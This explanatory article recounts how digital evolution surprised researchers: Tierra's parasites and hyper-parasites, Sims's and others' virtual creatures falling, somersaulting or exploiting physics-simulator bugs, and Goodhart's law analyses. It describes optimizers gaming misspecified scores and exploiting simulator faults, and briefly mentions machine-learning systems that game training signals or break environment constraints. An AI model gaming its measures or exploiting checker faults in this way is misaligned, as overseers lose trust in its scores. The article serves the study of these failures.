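# Surprising behaviors discovered by accident in digital evolution and artificial life

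## What digital evolution is and why it surprises its own programmers

Digital evolution is evolution that runs inside a computer. A program copies a population of digital genomes with occasional errors and lets some leave more copies than others, so the population changes over many rounds. Engineers use it to design robot gaits, lenses and circuits. Biologists use it to study evolution more easily than they can in living organisms. It partly overlaps with artificial life, the study of lifelike processes, such as self-copying and evolution, in systems that people build. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named that field in 1986. Some artificial life research uses chemistry instead of computers, and much of digital evolution is engineering that isn't meant to study life.

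Digital evolution rests on the idea that evolution does not need DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition. In a computer, replication means copying a stretch of data, variation means changing some of the copy at random, and competition means that some candidates leave more offspring than others. Some researchers conclude that such a system is a real instance of evolution rather than a simulation. Others were unimpressed, including the biologist John Maynard Smith, who complained in 1994 of "fact-free science" in artificial life. A population can do something its programmer never expected whether or not biologists have anything to learn from it.

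### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a loop that copies candidates, changes the copies and chooses which ones reproduce. Suppose an engineer wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The genome, the data that the algorithm copies, is a list of three numbers between 0 and 1 that set the robot's stride length, step rate and forward lean. A simulator, a program that imitates the physical world, works out what a robot with those settings would do by calculating the forces at each small step in time. An evaluator then scores the result. The evaluator is usually code, though in some projects it is a trained model or a person looking at a screen. The fitness function is the automatic score that the algorithm uses to choose which candidates reproduce. Here it is the distance in metres that the robot covers in ten simulated seconds.

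The engineer starts with four random genomes. The numbers are made up.

| Robot | Stride, rate, lean | Score (metres) | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 2 | deletes it |
| B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 5 | keeps it and makes one copy |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1 | deletes it |
| D | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 4 | keeps it and makes one copy |

Deleting A and C is selection, and copying B and D is replication. The algorithm also changes one number at random in each copy, which is a mutation. B's copy has a lean of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and D's copy has a step rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The population is back to four, and the simulator runs again. Suppose B and D score 5 and 4 as before, D's copy scores 3, and B's copy scores 9. The average has risen from 3 metres to 5.25 in one generation. In the next round B and its copy survive, and the loop continues for hundreds or thousands of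 rounds.

Many real algorithms also recombine two parents, taking some numbers from each. Many choose parents by lottery instead of keeping the top half. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a candidate's chance of being chosen at each draw is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, so B would have a chance of 5 in 12 and C would still have 1 in 12.

B's copy may have covered 9 metres because leaning further forward makes for a faster walk. Or the robot may have pitched over at the start and slid along on its face, because the engineer gave the floor too little friction. The score is 9 either way, and the loop treats the two robots the same. Researchers like to say, as shorthand, that evolution "cheats" in the second case, but no candidate intends anything. The algorithm copied the genome because it had a high score, even though the score came from a flaw in the simulated floor.

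### Evolution without a score

Digital evolution resembles animal breeding when a fitness function determines which candidates reproduce. Just as horse breeders pair their fastest horses because they want speed, an engineer who wants robots that walk pairs the ones that travel furthest, because distance seems a reasonable measure of walking.

The other common arrangement, open-ended evolution, has no written score. The candidates are digital organisms, self-copying programs that compete for processor time or memory. A program that copies itself faster, or fits into less memory, leaves more descendants without anybody ranking it. The experimenter still decides a great deal, including which instructions the programs can use, how often copying goes wrong, and which programs the system removes when memory fills up, but sets no target outcome. Lehman and colleagues use "open-ended" in this broad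 sense. Some artificial-life researchers reserve the term for systems that go on producing new forms indefinitely, which is much harder to achieve.

An engineer who writes a fitness function has a task in mind, so it makes sense to say that the sliding robot fails at it. In open-ended evolution the organisms have no such task. The parasites that appeared in Tierra, an early system of self-copying programs, were unforeseen, but it would be odd to call them a failure.

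### Surprise, and why the source code does not prevent it

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", where the expectations may come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They stress that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. It therefore depends on both the system and the person watching it. Output that astonishes a newcomer may be routine to a veteran. The reverse also happens, as when a doctoral student thought a pattern in her results was trivial but a passing bioinformatician told her it was a scoop. Readers who get the explanation along with the story will often find the outcome obvious because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome.

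For many programs, nobody can know the outcome without running them, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Lehman and colleagues use it to explain how people can be surprised by a program they wrote themselves. An algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, and ordinary software is built to be predictable, but a careful reading of the code does not always reveal everything the program can do.

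The best-known form of the result is the halting problem. Suppose a checker could read any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. Then one could write a second program that takes a program's text, runs the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When the second program is given its own text, the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so no such checker can exist. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument from stopping to every non-trivial property of what programs do, which rules out a general method for reading code and predicting how it will behave.

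The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but they don't show that any particular run is unpredictable. An evolutionary run usually ends after a set number of generations, so anyone can learn the outcome by waiting, and the same random numbers will produce the same outcome again. In practice, the engineer can't predict the outcome from the loop alone, which contains nothing about gaits and could breed lenses just as well. What evolves depends on how the simulator and the evaluator treat each possible genome, and there are far too many genomes to check. A genome of only 100 binary digits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ variants. Suppose that one variant in 100,000 triggers a fault in the simulator. An engineer who tries ten genomes by hand will almost certainly miss it. A run of 1,000 candidates over 1,000 generations tests up to a million genomes, and would hit the fault about ten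 times even if it drew them at random. Because selection favors high scores, one hit can be enough to fill the population with descendants if the fault raises the score.

### Four kinds of surprise

Lehman and colleagues sorted their stories into four rough groups.

- Misspecified fitness functions: a candidate can maximize the score without achieving what the experimenter wanted, as when creatures bred for speed grew tall and simply fell over.
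- Exploited bugs, or "unintended debugging": the high score comes from a fault in the software or hardware, as when robots in a video game walked straight up the walls. Where the fault lies in the simulation, this is a simulator exploit.
- Valid solutions beyond expectation: the candidate really does the task, by a route that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible, as when a six-legged robot walked on its elbows.
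- Convergence with biology: the outcome resembles something in nature although the medium is utterly different, as with Tierra's parasites.

The same behavior can count as exploiting a bug or a poorly chosen measure, depending on what the engineer intended. If the engineer entered the wrong friction value, the sliding robot is exploiting a bug. If the floor is meant to be icy, the simulator is correct, and the mistake was to measure distance when the engineer wanted steps.

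Some of these groups also appear outside evolution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 further stories from other branches of machine learning and sorts them into five overlapping categories. One category, systems that game a training signal, closely resembles the misspecified fitness function. Another, systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, closely resembles the exploited bug. Convergence with biology has no separate category, which makes sense because the collection is no longer mainly about evolution.

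### Goodhart's law

The trouble with misspecified fitness functions is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

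The slogan covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, which it credits to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks the goal imperfectly. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will not get the best players. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes candidates out of the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other aims games the measure. The extremal mechanism probably fits digital evolution best. Among robots with random genomes, the ones that get furthest may well be the ones that take some steps, but there is no particular reason to expect that to hold after ten thousand generations of selection for distance.

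*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a very simple model to study how badly a measure can fail to track a goal. In the model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them, at first assumed independent of *G*. Only the best fraction *α* of candidates, as judged by *M*, is kept. How well *M* still tracks *G* among those candidates as *α* shrinks towards zero depends on the tail of *ξ*, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur.

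If goal and discrepancy both follow the normal bell curve, the correlation between *M* and *G* falls to zero so slowly that selecting harder keeps helping for a long time. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average *G* stops rising. Pushing *M* further is then useless but harmless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. The strong law applies when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. The correlation then turns negative, and every further gain in *M* tends to lower *G*. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed discrepancies is that, with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can already be counterproductive, and that selecting the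 top 1 percent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

A simulator with a bug that occasionally gives a huge score looks a lot like the thick-tailed case. Keeping the better half of four robots is mild selection in a single round, but ten rounds of halving leave about one candidate in a thousand. The comparison is loose because the model draws its candidates once from a fixed distribution, while evolution keeps breeding new ones from the winners. If anything, that should make the problem worse. It is also doubtful that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, since a robot that slides on its face isn't walking at all, and the measure is most wrong in cases like this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the discrepancy depends on the goal, and the expected value of *G* can fall without limit as *M* rises.

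An experimenter who reads only the scores sees *M* going up throughout. In most of the known cases, people discovered the unplanned behavior because they happened to watch a video, distrust a number or open a file. It is unclear how many other unplanned behaviors went unnoticed, and whether any method could find them without such luck.

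## Parasites among self-copying programs in Tierra, 1990 to 1992

Tierra was one of the first systems in which unplanned behavior evolved and was documented in detail. Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, first ran it successfully on the night of January 3, 1990. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), Ray recalled that he had expected to spend years modifying the design. But that same night, programs that could reproduce only by running their neighbors' code, which Ray called parasites, came to dominate the memory. Tierra automatically kept an unusually thorough record, but Ray still had to read code by hand to learn what had evolved.

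### The simulated computer

Ray visited Los Alamos National Laboratory shortly before he wrote Tierra. Christopher Langton and most of the artificial life group there doubted that his idea of mutating, self-copying programs would work, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program. The journalist Levy (1992) explains in *Artificial life* that such programs also posed a safety problem, since they would be hard to eradicate if they ever spread to other machines. Langton and his colleague Doyne Farmer suggested running them on a computer simulated inside a real one, so that their code would be meaningless anywhere else.

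Ray describes the simulated computer in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Its memory, which he called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a sequence of instructions in the soup and has its own simulated processor, with a few registers that store numbers such as an address or a length. The system gives each organism a short slice of processor time in turn. Ray could choose how the size of the slice depends on the organism's length. Equal slices favor short programs, which need fewer steps to copy themselves, while slices proportional to length favor neither short nor long ones.

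When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting organisms from the top of a queue. Newborn organisms join at the bottom. An organism that makes an error usually moves up one place, and one that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions usually moves down one. The reaper therefore tends to remove old and error-prone programs first. It frees their memory but leaves their code in the soup.

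Variation comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy. Most instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

Ray started each run with a single hand-written organism, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. It finds its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and allocates a block of memory of that length. A copy routine then fills the block one instruction at a time, and the ancestor releases the copy as a new organism. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and later ones take 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once. The soup filled with some 375 organisms after about 400,000 instructions, which took roughly two minutes on Ray's laptop.

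### Addressing by template

In most machine languages, a jump names the exact address where execution should continue, and a mutation in that number sends the program somewhere useless. Ray replaced these addresses with an idea from molecular biology, where proteins bind wherever their surfaces fit, without using coordinates. Tierra has two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1, and a jump uses a short run of them, called a template, instead of an address.

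1. The processor reaches a jump instruction followed by a template, for example 0 0 0 1.
2. The system searches outward through memory in both directions for the nearest complementary template, 1 1 1 0.
3. If it finds one within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, execution continues just after that template.
4. If it finds none, it records an error and ignores the jump.

The search can extend beyond the organism's own code. Ray let only the organism itself write in its memory, but any organism can read and run its neighbors' code. Organisms are about 80 instructions long, so several neighbors are usually within the search distance.

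### How 45 instructions copy themselves

In the ancestor, the template 1 1 0 0 marks the start of the copy routine, and 1 1 1 0 marks the end of the program. In Ray's worked example, a mutation flips the one bit that differs between them, turning the first marker into a second end marker about halfway through the program. An organism born with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and produces a daughter that contains only its first 45 instructions. Going by Ray's listing, the mutant already has to run a neighbor's copy routine to do this, because the marker for its own routine has changed.

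The daughter, which Ray named 0045aaa, has no copy routine at all. Alone it can't reproduce. Near an ancestor it can:

1. It measures itself and stores its own address and its length, 45, in its registers.
2. It requests a block of 45 instructions.
3. It calls the routine marked 1 1 0 0. It contains no such template, so the search finds the one in a neighbor.
4. Its processor runs the neighbor's routine, which copies whatever the registers point to. They point to the parasite.
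5. The routine ends, execution returns to the parasite's own code, and the parasite releases its daughter.

The host loses no code or processor time to the parasite, so the parasite harms it only by competing for space and time. Ray calls this informational parasitism because information is all the parasite uses from its host.

The copy routine executes ten instructions for each instruction it copies, so copying takes about 800 executed instructions for the 80-instruction ancestor and 450 for the 45-instruction parasite, or 44 percent fewer. If the rest of the process takes the same number of instructions for both, a parasite makes about seven copies in the time an ancestor makes four. This assumes that both get equal time slices and that the parasite always has a copy routine within reach.

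Once parasites become common, many of them are too far from a host. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die off until the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Parasites also kept other organisms from disappearing. Ray put 20 host populations of different lengths into one soup with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only eight remained. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 populations survived, including the parasite's.

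### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some organisms of length 79 resisted the parasite 0045aaa. When Ray placed the parasite between two copies of one such organism, 0079aab, it reproduced a little and then died out. In the same test with the ancestor, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. Populations of length 79 organisms kept parasites out for long periods, but parasites of length 51 occasionally got in. One of these, 0051aao, is a copy of 0045aaa in which seven instructions of unknown origin have replaced one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of length 51 against 0079aab, and none could invade.

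Ray's technical papers report these tests without explaining the immunity, but Levy gives a mechanism. An immune host stopped recording its location after each reproduction. A parasite that relied on finding that information in the registers then lost its own location and length. The host had to measure itself again for each reproduction, which used extra processor time. The parasites that overcame the immunity had also evolved to measure themselves again.

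Hyper-parasites harmed parasites more than immunity did. Ray's example, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite calls its copy routine, the routine makes one copy of the parasite and then jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The loop writes the hyper-parasite's location and length into the registers of the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

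The survivors were closely related to their neighbors, and some came to depend on them. Organisms 61 instructions long jump to a template at the end of a program instead of the beginning. The jump lands in the tail of the neighbor just before them in memory, and execution continues into their own first instruction. Without a similar neighbor there, they cannot reproduce. Ray suggests that the arrangement spread because it allowed shorter genomes. These organisms use templates of three instructions instead of four and are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor.

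Cheaters then evolved among them. A cheater of only 27 instructions sits between two cooperating neighbors and captures the processor as execution passes from one to the other.

Lehman and colleagues write that Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. That is true of the parasites and their hosts, and Levy says the first arms race took ten minutes. But Ray says the full sequence took a billion executed instructions, which would have taken his laptop about three and a half days at 12 million an hour.

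### Shorter and faster self-copiers

The parasites got shorter by leaving out the copy routine, but programs that kept it shrank too. Ray found that selection for small size reduced these programs to between 22 and 30 instructions within about 300 million executed instructions. The shortest, with 22 instructions, executes 146 instructions to copy itself, making it 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor.

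A stranger organism appeared at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. The new organism copies three instructions in each pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling, so it jumps back a third as often. Ray thought the implementation was clever but so muddled that no human would have written it.

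The same organism also has a genome of 36 instructions, but it doubles its measured length and requests memory for 72. In that run, Ray had set each time slice equal to the organism's allocated memory, a setting meant to favor neither long nor short programs. The unused half of the organism's memory therefore doubled the processor time it received for its genome. Tierra has no explicit fitness score to exploit, but organisms could exploit its rule for allocating processor time in much the same way.

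### How Ray found out what had evolved

Levy describes the first sign of parasites, which appeared on a live bar chart of the number of organisms of each length in the soup. Bars just below 80 began to grow, as Ray had hoped, and then one appeared at 45. The chart could not distinguish a parasite from a self-sufficient program of the same length. Ray thought that a program needed at least 60-odd instructions to copy itself, so he concluded that the 45s must be using another program's code. He was right about the 45s, but the 22-instruction self-copier later showed that his minimum was far too high.

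A program called the genebank manager kept the permanent record. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explains that one version saved any new genotype (an exact sequence of instructions) that had reproduced twice and produced at least one identical offspring. With each genotype it stored the parent's name, the time of origin, and the instructions executed and errors made in the first two reproductions. Several days of running yielded more than 29,000 genotypes of over 300 lengths. In the most chaotic periods of long runs, no organism produced offspring even of its own length, so this version would have had nothing to save.

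No stored field records whether an organism is a parasite or a cheater. Ray worked out the types by growing organisms alone and in pairs with mutation switched off, and by reading their code to trace where execution went. By his account, just describing the first runs and making the results available took two years. He found one behavior only because an experiment went wrong. He turned off mutation to stop evolution, but the organisms kept evolving, and he discovered that they were mixing pieces of their code in their offspring. Ray thought this was probably because parasites cannot distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

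Ray may have missed much of what happened, partly because he did not examine the run of 15 billion instructions in detail. He found the unrolled loop because he looked closely at one organism present at the end. He also suspected that he noticed ecological patterns because he was trained as an ecologist, and he expected biologists with other specialties to recognize other patterns.

### How much the design allowed for

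Ray did not program any of these relationships. He wrote the ancestor to test the simulator and gave it only the ability to copy itself. In 1992 he told the University of Delaware's Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types".

Ray built a system in which parasites could evolve. He designed the instruction set to survive mutation, and he let organisms run each other's code. Because Tierra uses template matching, an organism that has lost a routine automatically finds the nearest copy, even if it belongs to another organism. In his 1991 paper, Ray pointed out that the operating system and the instruction set determine whether organisms can become predators, parasites or partners. The paper appeared after the first runs, though, so it is weak evidence of what he foresaw.

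At least the first mutation leading to the parasite 0045aaa was close to inevitable. Each instruction has five bits, so the copying error rate is one flip per 5,000 to 12,500 bits copied. The bit that separates the ancestor from a parent of 0045aaa is copied once per reproduction, which takes about 813 executed instructions. Copying errors alone should flip that bit somewhere in the soup about once every four to ten million executed instructions, and background mutations shorten the wait. Ray reports that parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions. They also kept reappearing in later runs, as expected if the design made them likely. Once they appeared, equal time slices gave them an advantage because they were short.

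The same argument doesn't extend easily to the later types. A hyper-parasite that differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions requires much more change than a single flipped bit, and the cooperators evolved in a population that hyper-parasites had already made uniform. Tierra's rules permitted these organisms, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted them from the rules. Perhaps the speed surprised Ray most. He told Levy, "In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted," so he had hoped for something of the kind, but not on the first night.

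### Whether the novelty ran out

Later critics in artificial life have argued that Tierra's novelty eventually levelled off, so it was not open-ended in the strict sense of producing new forms indefinitely. Some of Ray's own results suggest the same. Under selection for small size, each run reached a minimum program length, 22 instructions in one and 27 or 30 in others, and stayed there however long it continued. In his longest runs with length-neutral selection, populations of programs around 80 instructions long persisted for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then shifted abruptly to lengths of 400 to 800. He had not yet seen them leave that range.

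Ray's main reply is that organisms are part of one another's environment. Each new way of exploiting a neighbor makes new defenses useful, so the set of useful adaptations can keep growing even though the simulated computer stays the same. On this view, a minimum length limits only how compact organisms can become. The unrolled loop is also evidence against an early plateau, because it is more complex than the ancestor's loop and Ray found it after 15 billion instructions. But it is one organism from the end of one run, so it can't show that new forms were still appearing at a steady rate. Measuring that rate would require statistics of evolutionary novelty, which other researchers developed later. Ray was not satisfied with what Tierra had produced. By 1993 he described it as something he had "just thrown together as an experiment", and he wanted to design a system in which multicellular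 organisms could evolve.

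## Virtual creatures that exploited their simulators, 1994 to 2014

Unlike Tierra's simulated computer, which did not imitate any real machine, a physics simulator can get the physics wrong, and its errors can raise a candidate's score. Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, ran into this problem when he evolved block creatures that swim, walk and jump. He showed the successful ones in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), a four-minute video that became one of the best-known products of digital evolution. His page for the video also points to a set of "bloopers", outtakes of creatures that score well by cheating in unexpected ways.

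### Sims's block creatures

A creature's body is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genome is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node gives the size of a block and how its joint bends, and an arrow from one node to another attaches the second block to the first. Two arrows to the same node produce a pair of identical legs, so a single mutation can lengthen both. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of segments, like a tail.

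Each node also contains a small control circuit, which the program copies along with the block. Sensors measure joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Other units add or multiply these signals or generate waves, and the outputs drive the joints like muscles. Sims did not specify the creatures' body shape or gait. He typically bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, kept the best fifth in each generation, and gave the higher scorers among them more offspring.

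For walking, fitness was the creature's average speed over the ground during a test of ten simulated seconds. Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run. Watching all of them was impractical, since 300 ten-second tests in each of 100 generations would add up to about 83 hours of footage.

### Falling over instead of walking

Sims hoped his creatures would evolve legs or snake-like bodies. According to Lehman and colleagues, his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

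When creatures are scored on average speed, tall ones can do well by falling over. A rigid pole of height *H*, with its mass spread evenly, has its center of mass at *H*/2. If the foot stays in place while the pole topples, the center of mass moves *H*/2 to one side, so its average horizontal speed over a test of *T* seconds is *H*/(2*T*). In a 10-second test, a 10-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second with no controller, and a 20-metre pole scores twice as much. One mutation can make a block taller, whereas walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

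A real pole would fall the same way, so this is a misspecified fitness function rather than a simulator exploit. Sims changed the test so that before scoring began, he switched off the muscles and friction and ran the simulation until the creature's center of mass stopped sinking. A frictionless floor can't push sideways, so the creature settles without gaining horizontal speed and can't prop itself up on splayed legs. But a tower with a broad base could still be standing when scoring began, and could fall later if it managed to tip itself.

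Creatures again exploited falling when Sims made pairs of them compete for control of a cube. He let their bodies settle first, as before, and placed each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. Some still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward and landing on top of it. It's hard to call that cheating, because the contest rewarded control of the cube regardless of how the creatures moved.

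### Jumping without leaving the ground

Virtual creatures also exploited two measures of jumping by being tall, as Lehman and colleagues describe. In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) evolved the creatures' bodies together with the neural networks that controlled them, and he selected for jumping. His method was much like Sims's, but he used a different simulator.

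Krčah's first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally also a tall tower that never moved. If the mass is spread evenly, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises its center of gravity to 14.5 cm, so a motionless tower taller than 29 cm scores higher.

Krčah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing, because its lowest block stays on the floor. This time the results looked odd before he watched the creatures, because some were extremely tall and their measured jumps had improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell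 head first, and swung the foot into the air. The falling head supplied the energy to lift the much lighter foot, so the simulated physics may have been correct.

Sims's fitness function for jumping suggests a third measure, which Lehman and colleagues do not mention. He used the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the somersault scores very low, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. Krčah instead chose the block that was lowest at the start and kept measuring its height after it had stopped being the lowest.

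### Free energy from fast twitching

Some of Sims's virtual swimmers exploited the way the simulator calculated motion. Lehman and colleagues report that these creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

At first Sims calculated motion with Euler's method, the simplest one available. It treats speed and acceleration as constant during each time step and updates them only between steps. When a part is moving back and forth, changes in force therefore always take effect too late.

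The error is easy to calculate for a weight on a spring. Let *x* be its distance from the resting position, *v* its speed, and *w* its frequency (2π times the number of swings per second). One Euler step gives:

- new *x* = *x* + *hv*
- new *v* = *v* − *hw*²*x*

The energy is proportional to *v*² + *w*²*x*². Substituting the new values cancels the terms containing *xv* and leaves the old energy multiplied by 1 + (*wh*)². The simulated spring therefore gains energy at every step, although a real spring without friction would conserve it.

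A part that swings ten times faster gains a hundred times as large a percentage of its energy in each step. With a time step *h* of a hundredth of a second, a part with *w* = 1 swings about once in six seconds and gains about 1 percent in 100 steps, or one simulated second. A part with *w* = 10 swings 1.6 times a second and gains 1 percent in every step, so after 100 steps it has about 2.7 times its starting energy.

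These numbers only illustrate why fast twitching worked, since Sims's creatures had muscles and moved against drag, unlike ideal springs. The published design suggests why the twitching parts were small. A muscle's strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it joined, while a part's mass depended on its volume. Halving a block's dimensions cuts its cross-section to a quarter but its mass to an eighth, so a small block can accelerate faster. If Sims's early version followed the same rule, small parts were the best source of free energy.

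Smaller steps reduce the error but take more computing time. In the example with *w* = 10, steps a tenth as long would cut the gain in one second from 170 percent to about 10 percent, but would require ten times as much calculation. The simulator Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error gets too large. With that method, fast twitching should mainly slow the calculation.

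### Bodies that popped off the ground and climbed walls

When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures exploited another fault in the same simulator, in its collision-handling code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. They say that after Sims patched such faults, the creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

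Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar fault in 2013 with soft robots, whose bodies consist of many small cells. Each cell is muscle or supporting material. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how finely it needed to calculate each robot's motion. It treated a body with many cells as less stable and used shorter time steps for it. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the exploit then worked as follows:

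1. The simulator assigned the small body a long time step.
2. The lowest cells moved so far between two steps that they ended up below the floor before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator pushed them back up to correct the impossible position.
4. The push gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied, and it vibrated swiftly across the ground.

A longer step makes the push much stronger. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 mm in a step of a thousandth of a second and 1 cm in a step of a hundredth. If the corrective force behaves like a compressed spring, as it often does in simulators, the stored energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives the cell a hundred times as much energy.

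In the spring example, the error depended on *w* multiplied by *h*. Sims's swimmers gained energy by raising *w*, and Cheney's robots gained it by raising *h*. The robots could do this only because their bodies determined how accurately the simulator tested them. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. Lehman and colleagues report no later exploit in this system.

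A third collision fault appeared in NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), a video game released in 2005 in which players train a team of robots that evolve while the game is running. The game encourages players to place walls in front of the robots so that the robots evolve to go around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls and over the top. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine they were using. After they fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

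Exploits were probably easiest to notice in NERO, where the player watches the robots evolve on screen. Lehman and colleagues describe the strange movements that Sims and Cheney found, but not whether the researchers first noticed the exploits from a score or an animation.

### An arm with a disabled motor

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long because a fault in the simulator had made the task harder.

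When the researchers watched the arm, they saw that its main motor was completely disabled, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it swung its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot a little towards the target. It repeated this until it reached the target.

The modified simulator contained a bug, but the arm gained nothing from it. The fitness function rewarded reaching the target, and the arm reached it, so its final score would probably have looked normal. The delay was suspicious only because Moriarty and Miikkulainen could compare it with earlier runs. If they had started with the modified simulator, they might have concluded that the task was simply difficult. Other researchers later saw similar workarounds, such as a robot arm that forced its disabled gripper open.

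### How far patching worked

Most of these accounts end after one round of repair. Taylor and Massey describe a less tidy case in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In 1999 and early 2000 they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, using a commercial physics engine from MathEngine, where they worked.

Swimmers were first scored by how far their center of mass moved. Many populations filled up with creatures that gave a single push and then drifted to a halt. Most of the initial random creatures barely moved, so one push was enough to win. These populations often got stuck there, because no small mutation turned a single push into a repeated stroke that scored higher.

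Sims had already given extra weight to speed near the end of the swimming test. Taylor and Massey found that this helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. They could also lengthen the test, and used tests of 10 to 50 simulated seconds, but concluded that no length could guarantee that a creature would keep swimming after the test ended.

Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their center of mass without swimming. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by how far its least-moved body part had traveled. That should defeat unfolding if one part stays roughly where it was, but it would still reward a creature that pushes once and drifts.

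The physics engine caused a separate problem when some creatures moved with forces too great for it to handle at time steps of a twentieth of a second. Errors built up until the engine calculated absurd speeds and the body appeared to explode. Taylor and Massey wrote automatic checks that stopped a creature's test if the engine issued too many warnings or if body parts moved too fast. Nobody had to watch, but the checks only worked for a failure that Taylor and Massey already knew about, and would have missed a creature that unfolded or pushed once.

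They suspected that switching engines would not solve the problem. They had also tried newer software, including the rival engine Havok, and every engine was unstable in some situations. They thought evolution would almost inevitably run into those situations. Sims had given the same warning in 1994 about any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error.

The evidence for an endless cycle of patches and new exploits is weaker than it seems from the individual stories. Krčah's second measure led directly to a second exploit, and falling returned in Sims's contest despite two precautions. But the wall-walking stopped after one fix, and the robots' vibrating did too, as far as Lehman and colleagues report. Researchers are more likely to publish a system once it works, though, so projects in which the exploits never stopped may be missing from the record. Taylor and Massey thought that a careful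 enough fitness function could presumably exclude every undesired behavior. But they objected that writing one defeated much of the purpose, since they wanted to describe a behavior in general terms and let evolution work out the details.

### Gaits and a vestigial fin

The same systems also produced surprising behaviors that did not exploit simulator faults. Some of Sims's creatures moved along the ground by wagging a limb in the air, which rocked the body forward. Several swimmers resembled water snakes. When Sims moved one of them onto simulated land and let it evolve further, its descendants crawled.

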